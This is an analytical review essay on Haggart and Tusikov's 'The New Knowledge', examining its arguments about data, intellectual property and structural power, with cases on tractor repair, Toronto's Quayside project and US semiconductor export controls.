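# The New Knowledge by Blayne Haggart and Natasha Tusikov: data, intellectual property and global power

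## The book and its theory of power

*The New Knowledge* (2023), by Blayne Haggart and Natasha Tusikov, is about data, intellectual property and political power. Haggart is a political scientist at Brock University in Ontario, and Tusikov studies regulation at York University in Toronto. Before her doctorate, Tusikov was a criminal intelligence analyst with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Centre for Free Expression's *Natasha Tusikov*. Rowman and Littlefield published the book in a series on digital technology and world politics, and Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council paid for an open-access edition. Haggart and Tusikov wrote it for non-experts, the officials and citizens who, in their view, can no longer leave patents and data rules to specialists. They concede that specialists will find much of the material familiar, but they add a theory that ties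 it together.

Haggart and Tusikov argue that companies and governments now operate in a knowledge-driven society, one in which creating and controlling knowledge has become an economic and social end in itself. By knowledge they mostly mean data and intellectual property (IP), the legal rights, such as patents and copyright, to control the use of intangible works. For example, a firm that made soil sensors for tractors used to earn its money by selling the sensors. Someone at a 2018 clean-technology conference explained to Haggart that there is now more money in almost giving the sensors away and selling access to the readings. Haggart and Tusikov claim that knowledge has become more important relative to other things, not that it used to be unimportant, and this is harder to test than a claim that something new has appeared.

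### Information, knowledge and data

*The New Knowledge* begins by distinguishing information from knowledge in a way that differs from ordinary usage. Haggart and Tusikov use *information* to mean reality itself, everything that exists whether or not anyone observes it. They use *knowledge* to mean a human interpretation of that reality, which always leaves things out. Their example is a heartbeat. The heart's pumping is information, and the number of beats somebody counts in a minute is knowledge. The count is correct and useful for some purposes, but it reveals nothing about most of what is happening in the heart.

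Haggart and Tusikov count data as a form of knowledge because somebody has to choose what to measure and what to ignore before recording any. Other writers, including the political economist Christopher May, treat data as the neutral material from which people build knowledge. Haggart and Tusikov think intellectual property also reflects human choices. Copyright law has historically protected a song's melody but not its beat, partly because Europeans considered melody the important part when they developed copyright. A different society could have chosen to protect other parts of a song.

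Haggart and Tusikov's main example of why data is not neutral is a hiring program at Amazon. In 2015 the company found that the program was ranking women's applications lower because Amazon had trained it on past applications, a disproportionate number of which came from men. Amazon corrected for this bias but eventually abandoned the program, since nobody could guarantee that it would not find another discriminatory way to sort candidates. Haggart and Tusikov, who rely here on press reporting from 2018, conclude that more or better data cannot fix such problems, because they arise from the nature of knowledge.

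Half of that seems right. The applications may have been accurate records of who applied to Amazon. The mistake was a human decision to use them as a guide to who should work there, and more careful record-keeping would not have fixed it. But the fact that every measurement involves a choice does not mean that better measurement is no help. Two people counting the same pulse make the same choice about what to measure, and one of them can still miscount. Amazon had a good reason to scrap its program because it could not show that the program was fair, but that is far from proof that no dataset could have done the job.

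### Structural power and the four structures

If knowledge always reflects somebody's choices, it matters who chooses. On this question, Haggart and Tusikov draw on the British scholar Susan Strange. According to Brown (1999), in *Susan Strange*, she created international political economy almost single-handedly. The field studies how politics and markets shape each other across borders.

Strange separated two kinds of power. Relational power, the familiar kind, is the power of one party to make another do something, as a robber with a gun does to a bank clerk. Structural power is the power to set the rules and norms under which others act, or in her words "the power to decide how things shall be done". Those who hold it can write rules that suit their own strengths, which gives them an advantage without having to threaten someone each time, as a robber must.

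She found four main sources of structural power:

- **Security:** the power to protect people from violence and natural threats, or to refuse them protection.
- **Production:** the power to decide what a society makes and who gets it.
- **Finance:** the power to grant or deny credit.
- **Knowledge:** the power to decide what counts as important knowledge, who creates it and who communicates it to whom.

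Other power structures exist, but they matter less than the four main ones. The International Olympic Committee, for example, has enormous structural power over sport, but most people who are not athletes can ignore it. Strange pictured the four main structures as the sides of a transparent pyramid, in a passage that Gwynn reproduces in *Susan Strange*. Companies as well as governments hold structural power and make rules. Haggart and Tusikov think that digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation long missed this, and so mostly criticized states.

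Haggart and Tusikov divide power over knowledge into two kinds. Knowledge-regulation is control over how people create, share and use knowledge, through means such as copyright law, censorship and telecommunications rules. It works much like control over credit or steel. Knowledge-legitimation is the power to decide what counts as knowledge, and so which experts deserve a hearing. It has no counterpart in the other structures of power. In Europe, this power passed from the Church to scientists with the Enlightenment. Haggart and Tusikov give the example of the American creation museum, where fundamentalist Christians present a religious story in a scientific form because science now sets the standard. In *Taking Knowledge Seriously* (2019), Haggart had applied an earlier version of this framework to two trade agreements, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the 2018 deal between the United States,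 Mexico and Canada.

### The information-imperium state

Strange explains what structural power is better than she explains how it passes from one group to another. To explain that shift, Haggart and Tusikov use the work of Robert Cox, a Canadian political economist who saw both the state and business as made up of groups with different interests. An environment ministry and a natural resources ministry have different goals, as do a bank and a carmaker, and each company looks for allies inside government. When officials and companies work together fairly steadily towards shared goals, they form what Cox calls a state-society complex. The strongest complex sets the general direction of the country.

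Haggart and Tusikov use the term *information-imperium state* for the complex that holds structural power over knowledge. The complex includes Google as well as the intelligence agencies, so the term does not mean a government. The word "imperium" conveys that control over knowledge is a form of dominance. They trace the complex to three developments, all American.

The earliest decision was to make strong IP rights central to trade policy. Industries that depended on IP, notably drug companies, lobbied Washington for stronger protection abroad from the 1970s, with much more success in the 1980s. Policymakers already feared losing their economic lead to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and they agreed. They offered other countries access to the American market in return for changes to IP law, and threatened to limit access for those that refused. The campaign peaked in 1995 with the Agreement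 on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which the United States had made one of its main conditions for agreeing to the World Trade Organization. TRIPS obliges every member to meet a minimum standard of IP protection, with some exceptions for health and for developing economies. Members can enforce it through the organization's dispute procedure, which makes it stronger than earlier IP treaties. By writing patents and copyright into a trade agreement, governments also accepted the idea that knowledge is mainly a commodity.

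In the 1990s the United States chose to commercialise the internet, until then largely an academic non-profit network. Companies came to run activities that had belonged to libraries or to private life. Google organised information, and Facebook hosted people's conversations. The US government responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with pervasive surveillance, which weakened a strong norm against it in liberal democracies. Google took up the practice commercially, and it eventually became the internet's main business model.

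This last link is the weakest. Haggart and Tusikov also hold that a society built on controlling knowledge requires surveillance, because nobody can collect data without observing something, or enforce a copyright without checking for copies. If so, companies had a motive to watch their customers even without the 2001 attacks. The two claims are compatible if the attacks explain how far surveillance went rather than why it exists, which seems to be roughly what the authors mean. It is then an open question how much the attacks changed Google's plans, and a comparison with a country that had no such security panic would help to answer it.

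### Dataism

Haggart and Tusikov call the change ideological rather than technological. One reason is that drug companies started it before most people had heard of the internet. Another is the belief that digital tools can measure human behaviour objectively, and that data is therefore a higher form of knowledge. The media scholar José van Dijck named this belief *dataism* in 2014, and the book extends the term to data about anything, including soil and machines. A dataist thinks that a large enough dataset needs no theory to interpret it because the correlations are enough, and that somebody who is good with data is therefore an expert on nearly everything. Dataism does not fit the drug companies of the 1980s, which wanted patents, so Haggart and Tusikov pair it with a second belief, that owning knowledge as a commodity is the foundation of economic success.

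Dataism helps to explain how a Google company whose only finished project was a set of street kiosks in New York could win the job of planning a district of Toronto. It can also shift blame from people to algorithms. In December 2020 the Stanford Medical Center in California used an algorithm to decide which staff should get the first Covid-19 vaccines. The list included only a handful of frontline staff, along with administrators and doctors working remotely. When employees protested, managers blamed "a very complex algorithm", but people had chosen the demographic and workplace variables it used.

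Belief cannot be the whole explanation, though. As Haggart and Tusikov point out, insurers and advertisers were selling predictions about people long before Google existed. Those firms lacked a cheap way to record what millions of people do from minute to minute. It seems safer to say that the technology made mass data collection possible and that dataism explains why so many people trust the results.

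### Is knowledge the dominant structure?

Put together, the argument has three premises:

1. Nothing fixes in advance which of the four structures dominates. Political struggle settles it, and the answer changes over time.
2. Those whose power rests on the dominant structure set the priorities of the whole society.
3. Knowledge now holds that place.

If this theory is right, anyone who wants to understand power today should ask who controls knowledge. Haggart and Tusikov are not quite consistent about how strong the claim is. In some passages they call control over knowledge "a primary vector" of power, which leaves room for others, but in other passages they clearly treat the knowledge structure as dominant.

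History reasonably supports the idea that dominance shifts and that priorities shift with it. War production drove American industry in the early 1940s, followed by manufacturing and then, in the 1980s, by finance. The book's best example is General Motors, which earned 66 percent of its profits from its financing business in 2004.

There is plenty of evidence that knowledge has now taken over from finance, but it is weaker. Haggart and Tusikov cite a McKinsey estimate that cross-border data flows grew 45 times larger between 2005 and 2016, and a 2019 OECD report that put the contribution of data transfers at 3.5 percent of world output. Despite the growth, that share is smaller than one would expect of something dominant, although a society can depend heavily on something that adds little to its measured output. They also report that intangible assets make up between 50 and 84 percent of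 the market value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. That range is wide, and the category includes brand names as well as patents. Market value is also what investors will pay, so a defender of finance could use the same figure to argue that the importance of knowledge depends on how financial markets value it.

General Motors, the book's example for finance, is also an example for knowledge. In 2017 the company spent three months logging the radio habits of about 90,000 drivers in Los Angeles and Chicago, minute by minute, "just because we could", as one of its directors told a newspaper. The comparison is awkward because finance accounted for two thirds of total profits, while Haggart and Tusikov describe the radio data only as a potential new source of revenue.

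Growth figures can't settle which of the four structures leads, since all four can grow at once. Better evidence comes from cases where interests conflict and one side has to give way. If production still leads, manufacturers should collect data mainly to make better products at lower cost. Rolls-Royce and Siemens use much of their data this way, but the tractor sensor, sold for almost nothing to get its readings, suggests otherwise. If finance leads, data businesses should grow and shrink with the supply of money. Haggart and Tusikov note that after the 2008 crash, investors who could not find decent returns elsewhere poured money into tech companies in the hope of monopoly profits. If security leads, governments should be willing to hurt their own knowledge companies to protect it. In October 2022 the United States sharply restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors. Haggart and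 Tusikov read this as an exercise of power over knowledge. A realist, who thinks states put security above everything, would say that the US government told its chip firms to give up a large market and the firms complied.

Haggart and Tusikov answer such rivals with Strange's argument that the four structures depend on one another. An army needs intelligence, which is knowledge, and weapons, which someone has to make and pay for. The same argument can start from any of the four. Strange granted that violence can settle any dispute, but most dealings between people never reach that point. This works well against a Marxist who says that production always comes first, or a realist who says the same of security. It doesn't show that knowledge comes first now. If anything, it makes that harder to show, because when all four structures depend on one another, almost any event can be counted as evidence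 for any of them. In TRIPS, for example, a knowledge industry got the rules it wanted, which is real evidence for Haggart and Tusikov, but Washington secured those rules by threatening to close its market for goods.

Strange's own emphasis on finance also gives little support for the idea that one structure dominates the others. Brown recounts that she insisted none of the structures necessarily dominates, yet believed to the end that understanding the world economy means understanding financial markets first. Part of her reason was that other scholars had neglected finance, which justifies studying it but does not show that it dominates. She also died in 1998, before Google's rise.

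Haggart has since changed the theory. In *Strangely inspired*, Haggart and Germain (2025) no longer treat the four structures as equal, and give knowledge a privileged place running through the other three. They also take up the political scientist Carla Norrlöf's complaint that Strange never supplied clear benchmarks, and propose four steps: find the bargains in which actors settle the rules of some field, list everyone involved or shut out, work out whose interests and which structure's logic prevailed, and trace the effects into the other structures. The 2023 book needed the test in the third step. Haggart and Germain try the method on finance, and find companies such as PayPal, Meta and Binance writing rules for digital money that central banks and regulators would once have written. But they offer this as a road map, not as deep empirical research, and they allow that private money does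 not yet directly challenge central banks' authority over national currencies. The revision also creates a problem, because if knowledge runs through every structure by definition, finding it at work in finance is no longer evidence that it has displaced finance.

The ranking is therefore unproven. But much of what Haggart and Tusikov say later about patents, data and the states that compete for them depends only on the weaker claim that control over knowledge is now one of the main ways to set rules for other people. TRIPS alone is strong evidence for that claim.

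## Intellectual property and data as commodities

TRIPS, the 1995 trade agreement on IP, made it easier for owners of knowledge to sell or withhold it across borders. Haggart and Tusikov think that treating knowledge as a commodity does harm. Their reasons come from Karl Polanyi, the political economist who wrote *The Great Transformation* (1944).

Polanyi called labour, land and money *fictitious commodities* because market economies have to buy and sell them even though nobody made them for sale. Labour is human activity, land is the natural world, and money is a way of keeping accounts. He argued that a market that treats them exactly like other goods will eventually destroy the society it depends on. Employers who see workers only as an input will wear them out, and owners who see land only as a stock of resources will make it unliveable. Societies have usually limited these markets rather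 than closed them, for instance with the eight-hour day, pollution laws and bankruptcy courts.

The political economist Bob Jessop added IP to Polanyi's list of fictitious commodities, because IP law turns ideas and cultural works into separate units that people can trade. Haggart and Tusikov add data, which they describe as a measure of human activity or the natural world that somebody captured because it seemed valuable. They worry that trade separates knowledge from its original purpose. For example, a doctor counts a patient's heartbeats to care for them, but an insurer can use the same count to refuse cover.

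### Protection and dissemination

The usual case for IP starts from the fact that creating something often costs far more than copying it. Disney spent 317 million dollars on the Star Wars film *The Last Jedi*, which anyone can download for free from a pirate site. Copyright lets Disney stop the copying and recover its money, but it also lets Disney decide who else may tell Star Wars stories to a large audience. Similarly, James Watt's patent on his steam engine let him block improvements to it for years. IP protection is meant to encourage new knowledge, but it restricts the use of the existing knowledge from which people make it. The political scientists Bruce Doern and Markus Sharaput call this the production-dissemination paradox.

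IP laws deal with the paradox by setting limits. Patents and copyrights expire, and many copyright laws make exceptions for research, education or parody. Haggart and Tusikov argue that no single set of limits is best for society, because each favours some kinds of work over others. Early hip-hop albums, for example, often consisted of dozens of short samples from other people's songs. Two scholars estimated that under later copyright rules the Beastie Boys would have lost $4.47 on every copy of *Paul's Boutique*. After the rules changed, musicians used fewer samples, disguised them or hired live players. The rules therefore affected what kind of music people made, and they hurt African American musicians more, because borrowing from earlier recordings was an important tradition for them.

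Haggart and Tusikov argue that IP now works mainly as a means of control. Some companies collect overlapping patents, known as *patent thickets*, so that newcomers have to pay for licences or risk a ruinous lawsuit. They also cite the economist Petra Moser, who found that most historical innovations in countries with patent laws happened outside the patent system. In some periods, countries without patent laws produced as many innovations as countries with them.

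Economists who defend patents accept that a patent raises prices and delays some later work, but they argue that without it there may be no invention at all, since a rival could copy a new drug for a fraction of what the original trials cost. William Nordhaus modeled this trade-off formally in the 1960s. A longer patent term encourages more inventions but keeps each one expensive for longer, so a government should extend the term only until the extra cost equals the extra benefit. Defenders can also point out that a patent obliges the inventor to publish how the invention works, which an inventor without a patent may keep secret. Moser's evidence doesn't quite refute them, because an inventor in a country without patents could still patent abroad.

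Haggart and Tusikov have a good reply when the public has already paid for the research. Governments fund much of the riskiest research, including work behind the Covid-19 vaccines, and a patent then gives a private company the reward. But someone still has to pay for the later trials and the factories. This is therefore a better argument for attaching conditions to public money than for doing without patents. The critics' case is much stronger on copyright. TRIPS generally requires protection for at least fifty years after an author's death, and Mexico gives a hundred. Few novelists would probably stop writing if their heirs got less.

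### Schwartz's three layers

Patent thickets matter for one industry at a time. To show what IP has done to the economy as a whole, Haggart and Tusikov rely on Herman Mark Schwartz (2021), who in *Global secular stagnation and the rise of intellectual property monopoly* sorts companies into three layers:

1. **Firms rich in IP.** They own patents, copyrights or brands, employ relatively few people and leave most of the manufacturing to others.
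2. **Firms with costly physical assets or tacit know-how,** meaning practical skill that is hard to write down. The expense of entering the business protects them from new competitors.
3. **Labour-intensive firms.** Almost anyone can compete with them, so they make their profits by keeping wages down.

An iPhone involves all three. Apple designs it and owns the IP. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the chips, for which an advanced factory costs about $20 billion and may be out of date within a few years. Hon Hai (Foxconn) assembles the phones. Schwartz compared the companies on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest firms between 2006 and 2020. Apple, with 118,000 employees, took 1.2 percent of their combined gross profit on 0.41 percent of their sales. Hon Hai had 803,000 employees and took 0.14 percent of the profit on 0.30 percent of the sales.

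Schwartz compares this arrangement to a fast-food franchise. McDonald's can decide how a restaurant operates without owning it, and Apple can do the same with a factory. Without enforceable IP and contracts, a supplier could copy the product and sell it in competition. Large car and oil companies of the 1960s also made monopoly profits, but they owned their factories and had to keep reinvesting in them. They also shared more of the money with a large workforce, partly because strikes were expensive.

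Schwartz argues that each layer now has its own reason not to invest. Apple has little need for new factories, a chip or glass maker fears building more capacity than it can sell, and an assembler or staffing agency uses little capital. When Apple wanted a new kind of screen glass, its supplier Corning was reluctant to expand, so Apple invested $200 million and got privileged access to the output.

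A similar hierarchy divides countries. Industrial countries received 323 billion dollars for the use of their IP in 2016, while low- and middle-income countries received 3 billion. The United States accounted for 38.4 percent of the world's receipts in 2015. Haggart and Tusikov take these figures from Durand and Milberg's *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains* (2020), which examines how intangible assets create market power in cross-border production networks.

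The sums have grown since then. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports in *Cross-border payments for the use of Intellectual Property* that payments to owners in other countries reached 528 billion dollars in 2021, 14 percent more than in 2020. It also gives a total of nearly a trillion dollars, but that adds payments to receipts and so counts most of the money twice. None of these figures accurately measures who owns valuable inventions, because WIPO counts franchise fees as well as licences for research, and because a company can move its patents, and the income from them, to a country with low taxes.

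### Did IP cause weak investment?

Haggart and Tusikov's main figure for investment is wrong. They report that the top American companies' capital spending fell from 74.5 to 45.8 percent of their gross profits between 1961–65 and 2014–18. In Schwartz's table, 74.5 percent is the top 200 firms' share of capital spending by all listed American firms, and that share is 49.8 percent in the later period. The table lists the ratio of capital spending to profits separately. Their employment figures are correct.

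| Top 200 listed US firms by profit | 1961–65 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed firms' gross profit | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Share of all listed firms' capital spending | 74.5% | 49.8% |
| Share of all listed firms' employees | 55.0% | 44.2% |
| Capital spending as a share of their own gross profit | 29.2% | 16.0% |

The corrected figures still support part of the argument. The biggest earners take about the same share of profits as before, but invest a much smaller part of them in buildings and equipment. The drop in employment is harder to interpret because the number of listed firms rose from 2,881 to 6,627, so the top 200 are now a smaller fraction of the total.

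The table implies that capital spending by listed firms outside the top 200 rose from roughly 18 to 27 percent of their gross profits. This counts against Schwartz's view that weaker firms also held back investment. It doesn't refute him, since many of his second-layer companies are large enough to be in the top 200, and losses at small firms lower the profit figure. But the fall in investment relative to profit happened among the top 200. For all listed firms together, the ratio fell much less, from 25.0 to 20.3 percent.

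Differences between industries suggest that IP might be the reason for the fall at the top. Among the world's 500 most profitable firms in 2010–18, drug companies spent about 22 percent of their pre-tax profit on physical capital, against 91 percent for carmakers. However, a drug company's main investment is research, which is largely salaries and so doesn't appear in these figures. Schwartz acknowledges this but replies that research spending does less to stimulate the rest of the economy. That may be true, but then the complaint is about the kind of investment as well as the amount.

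Some economists instead think rising inequality has left too few people with money to spend, and others blame shareholders who demand dividends. Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake, in *Capitalism without Capital*, stress that intangible assets spread easily to other firms and are hard to resell after a failure. Schwartz answers that companies do buy failed firms' patents, as Google did when it paid 12.5 billion dollars for Motorola Mobility and its 17,000 patents. Schwartz (2023), in *Accounting for intangibles*, returns to this dispute and again treats legal rights and corporate power as central.

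He makes a clever point against those who blame shareholders. American firms pay out the most to shareholders, yet the American economy has grown faster than the rich-country average since 1992. But the United States is also home to most of the leading IP-rich companies, so its faster growth counts against his argument too. He could reply that America benefits from profits earned abroad while other countries bear the cost. The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because productivity growth was already slowing in the 1970s, before most of the changes in IP law he describes. His data also end in 2018, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since spent enormous sums on data centres, so low capital spending was not a permanent feature of such companies.

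The figures therefore show that high profits, valuable IP and low spending on physical capital often went together, but they do not show that IP law caused the low spending. A better test would follow similar companies before and after a legal change, such as the 1998 court decision that let American banks patent business methods.

### Who controls a tractor?

Selling a tractor sensor cheaply to collect its readings is part of a larger change in farming. John Deere's chief technology officer has said that the company employs more software engineers than mechanical design engineers, and he describes its tractors as "mobile sensor suites".

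Climate FieldView, a farming service owned by the chemical company Bayer, shows how the data business works. Sensors record data such as soil moisture and temperature as a farmer works a field. The licence says that the farmer owns this data but must let the company use it. The company combines it with data from other farms and public sources, such as government satellites, and sells farmers the resulting forecasts and recommendations, which the company owns. Haggart and Tusikov conclude that farmers own their data without controlling it. Leaving the service also gets harder each year, because a longer record of the same fields is worth more, and a farmer who changes brands may lose the use of it.

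A manufacturer can also keep control of the machine. Copyright covers the software that runs a tractor, and in many countries it is illegal to break the digital locks on that software, even to repair the tractor. The licence adds further conditions, which the company can enforce remotely over the internet. Deere has remotely shut down construction equipment in China when buyers missed payments. In 2016 Google's Nest disabled the Revolv, a device for controlling household appliances, after deciding to stop supporting it. Remote control can also be useful, as when Samsung disabled phones that were catching fire that same year.

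Farmers mind this most when a machine breaks down during harvest and only an authorised dealer has the software to diagnose the fault. Some in Canada and the United States have resorted to pirated Deere software from Poland and Ukraine. Others pay a premium for old tractors without computers. Manufacturers reply that unauthorised repairs can be unsafe or expose a machine to hackers. This concern is serious for medical devices, but less so for generators or coffee makers.

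In January 2023 Deere promised to supply farmers and independent mechanics with repair tools and software on "fair and reasonable terms". In return the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' organisation, agreed not to support right-to-repair laws. The book's account ends with this agreement. A few months later Colorado passed a law on the repair of farm equipment. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, joined by Illinois and Minnesota, sued Deere, alleging that it monopolised repairs by keeping its full repair software for authorised dealers. The European Union adopted a repair directive in 2024 and gave member states until 31 July 2026 to put it into national law, but it covers products such as phones and washing machines, not tractors.

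This is probably the best case in the book, because the legal right leads so directly to practical control. A company that owns the copyright in a few programs can decide who may fix a machine that somebody else has paid for. Commodification is less clearly the problem. Haggart and Tusikov describe the repair movement as a pushback against treating knowledge as a commodity, but an independent mechanic who wants to sell repairs and the Federal Trade Commission, which wants more competition, are both asking for a freer market.

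### Surveillance and the dispute with Zuboff

According to Haggart and Tusikov, a knowledge-driven society requires surveillance, both to collect data and to enforce IP. A tractor that transmits data about its own work is one example. They add that the demand for surveillance has no natural limit. A company that sells data sees any activity it doesn't record as lost income, and a security agency sees it as a threat it might miss. Citizens may come to think the same way, which is why Haggart and Tusikov expect privacy laws to face strong resistance.

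The word "requires" is too strong, because owners can enforce some kinds of IP without monitoring users. A drug company, for example, can usually find out whether a rival is infringing its patent by looking at what the rival sells. The word fits data and digital copyright much better, since a streaming service or a maker of connected tractors can monitor every customer at very little cost.

Haggart and Tusikov reject the term *surveillance capitalism*, which Shoshana Zuboff popularised in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, for two main reasons. First, Zuboff presents surveillance capitalism as a break with earlier capitalism, whereas they follow Polanyi in thinking that markets have always tried to turn new things into commodities. They complain that the word "unprecedented" appears 114 times in her book, and that someone who sees no precedents will overlook remedies that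 have worked before. Second, they think the term describes a means rather than the end. Companies watch people in order to own valuable knowledge, and they also want knowledge about things such as soil and engines.

The farm case supports Haggart and Tusikov's second point, because a law that protected only personal privacy would do little for a farmer whose soil data effectively belongs to Bayer. The disagreement about novelty is smaller than it looks, since they themselves write that liberal democracies have never before watched everyone on this scale. Zuboff's term is still a reasonable name for the part of the economy she mostly writes about, in which companies such as Google and Facebook make money by predicting what people will do.

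### Is data like labour?

If data is another fictitious commodity, Polanyi's warning about labour should apply to it. The warning depends on labour not being produced for sale and on workers being harmed when they sell too much of it.

Data often lacks the first feature, because it is produced for sale. A heartbeat exists whether or not anyone wants to buy it, but a record of the heartbeat doesn't, and the tractor sensor's maker installs it to produce something to sell. Haggart and Tusikov call data a natural by-product of human activity in one chapter and something produced for a purpose in another. Their definition of knowledge supports the second description, since it holds that somebody must decide what to measure before there is any data. Much IP is also made for sale, as Disney's *The Last Jedi* was.

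Data and ideas lack the second feature in its original form. An employer who takes sixteen hours of a worker's day leaves the worker exhausted, but a company can copy a soil record a thousand times without harming the soil or erasing the farmer's copy. If anything, the danger is too little use, because everyone could use data and ideas at once but companies make them scarce by restricting access. Polanyi was worried about too much use.

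The analogy with labour works better when the data describes a person. People can't easily be separated from their medical history, just as workers can't be separated from their labour. Someone who knows that an insurer is watching may behave differently or avoid the doctor. Selling such data can harm the person it describes, so limits on its sale make sense, as they do on working hours. For soil readings and software, the more familiar argument about monopoly explains most of the harm, and Polanyi's isn't needed.

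## How the United States, China and the European Union compete over knowledge

A company that profits from patents or data usually has a home government with reasons to help it. Haggart and Tusikov think governments do this in two main ways, depending largely on whether the country's companies already own valuable knowledge.

### Two national strategies

*Knowledge feudalism*, the strategy of countries that are ahead, combines strong IP rights and control over data with free movement of knowledge between countries. These policies support each other, though they appear contradictory. Google can operate worldwide only if it can move the data it collects across borders, and a drug company can collect royalties abroad only where governments enforce its patents.

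*Digital economic nationalism* is the strategy of countries trying to catch up. The government coordinates a national effort to create valuable IP and data and keep control of them. It may fund research in chosen industries, buy software from local suppliers or set up a sovereign patent fund, which acquires patents to help domestic firms. It encourages those firms to share knowledge with one another but not foreigners. Haggart and Tusikov stress that the strategy is neither ethnic nor inherently authoritarian, since Canada and the European Union, as well as China, pursue it.

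The word "feudalism" comes from Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite, who wrote in 2002 about *information feudalism*, the transfer of knowledge from a common pool into private hands through intellectual property rights. Haggart and Tusikov extend the idea to data and technical standards, and treat open borders as part of the strategy.

The critic Evgeny Morozov dislikes feudal language for digital monopolies. According to Durand's *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*, Morozov argues that capitalists have always taken some wealth by coercion, so a digital monopoly is still capitalist, and that the big technology companies invest tens of billions in research. His objection applies mainly to people who think capitalism is giving way to something else. Haggart and Tusikov don't think so, and they use feudalism only as a metaphor for private monopoly power. But Morozov's point about research still has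 some force, because Google had to build its search engine, unlike a feudal lord, who lived off land he had not made.

### Control matters more than borders

The usual case for free trade is that each country does best by specialising in what it makes relatively well and trading for the rest. Unlike the buyer of an imported car, a firm that licenses a foreign patent gets only permission to use an invention, on terms that the owner sets. The owner can also block improvements, as James Watt did. Haggart and Tusikov conclude that open borders for knowledge can produce global monopolies rather than the competition that open borders for goods are supposed to produce.

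They contrast their two strategies with two older debates:

| Debate | What the two sides disagree about |
|---|---|
| Protectionism or free trade | Whether goods should cross borders freely |
| Techno-nationalism or techno-globalism | Whether technology should cross borders freely |
| Digital economic nationalism or knowledge feudalism | Who controls knowledge, wherever it goes |

Who controls data is a separate question from where it is stored. In 2019 Estonia opened a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where servers hold sensitive Estonian data under Estonia's full jurisdiction. A Canadian farmer's soil readings, by contrast, could be stored on a server in the next town while the equipment company decides who uses them.

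The central claim, that control matters more than whether the border is open, seems right. It doesn't imply that one country's gain is another's loss, though Haggart and Tusikov say this is very hard to avoid. Until the 1970s Canadian officials were wary of stronger IP rights because Canada paid out more in royalties than it received. But a country that pays for a foreign medicine may gain far more than it spends. Whether Canada lost depends on what it got for the money and whether it could have got the same thing for less.

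### Quayside

In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a quasi-government agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, which Google had created two years earlier, to plan Quayside, a neighbourhood full of sensors on 12 acres of industrial land. Tusikov explained in York University's *LA&PS professor's book explores 'datafied' world* that the announcement prompted *The New Knowledge* because it didn't say who would own the intellectual property and the data.

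Canadian politicians hoped Toronto would develop urban technology to sell worldwide, with a new Google campus at the centre. Earlier governments had built the country's car industry by attracting American factories. But while a car factory employs many people, a technology company can keep the patents and send the profits home.

In 2018 a leaked document showed that Sidewalk Labs wanted its design partners to sign over all rights to their technology, including the right to sell it worldwide. If a partner could not transfer the rights, Sidewalk Labs asked for an exclusive, royalty-free worldwide licence. Companies that commission designs often ask to own them. But the developer Julie Di Lorenzo, who had resigned from Waterfront Toronto's board, pointed out that the demand fitted badly with the promise that local technology firms would benefit.

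The critics, whose position Haggart and Tusikov call digital economic nationalist, wanted Toronto, Ontario and Canada to get a fair share of the rights. Some also wanted the data to stay in Canada. Sidewalk Labs promised only its "best efforts" to keep it there, and some experts thought a firm requirement might break Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. That agreement mostly bans *data localisation*, or rules that make companies keep data in the country where they collect it. Toronto had not negotiated the agreement, but it had less bargaining power as a result.

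In November 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed to share a yet undecided percentage of revenue from technologies tested at Quayside. It had previously offered Canadians access only to the patents it registered in Canada, and it now extended the offer to patents it registered anywhere in the world. This concession mattered because a patent applies only in the country that grants it, so a Canadian exporter also needs permission to use the patents registered in its foreign markets.

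Sidewalk Labs withdrew from Quayside in May 2020, blaming the uncertainty of the pandemic. Haggart and Tusikov also point to changing priorities inside Google and to Sidewalk Labs' failure to secure land beyond the original 12 acres. Ontario's auditor general had alleged in 2018 that Sidewalk Labs received preferential treatment in the bidding. Local opposition slowed the approval process, but the collapse is weak evidence that a dispute over data can defeat a technology company. Two years of pressure did improve the terms, so Quayside is better evidence about bargaining, although the value of those terms is unknown because the project was never built.

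### The United States

Haggart and Tusikov call the United States the leading knowledge-feudalist state. Strong IP rights have been part of its official National Security Strategy since the mid-2000s, alongside nuclear weapons and military readiness. When an interviewer asked about US strategy on global privacy policy in 2021, Commerce Department official Christopher Hoff put fighting data localisation "in any form" first.

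A country's economic position seems to shape its principles on intellectual property (IP). Until 1891, the United States gave foreign authors no copyright protection, and American publishers reprinted British novels without paying for them. It became a leading defender of IP after its own industries had a lot to protect.

US policy on data has been less consistent since 2023. In October 2023 the US Trade Representative withdrew support for proposed World Trade Organization rules that would have guaranteed free data flows and restricted localisation, in order to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. A government devoted to its dominant data companies would probably not have done this, so Robert Cox's picture of a state as a set of groups with different aims explains the decision better than the label "feudalist" does. In April 2025 a Justice Department rule also began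 to restrict bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. Yet the United States still favoured free flows, at least for incoming data, and in July 2025 it obtained a commitment from Indonesia to let personal data move to the United States.

Semiconductors are a harder case. On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised these a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Haggart and Tusikov admit that the 2022 controls are somewhat hypocritical given US support for free flows. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The US government can therefore stop a factory in Taiwan from selling to a customer in China even though the chips never enter the United States, which fits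 the claim about control very well.

In 2026 the government loosened some controls and tightened others:

- In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.
- In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters generally still need licences to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
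- In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made more licence exceptions available for exports to the United Arab Emirates.
- On 16 November the Commerce Department announced an interim final rule on sales to data centres abroad, reported by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

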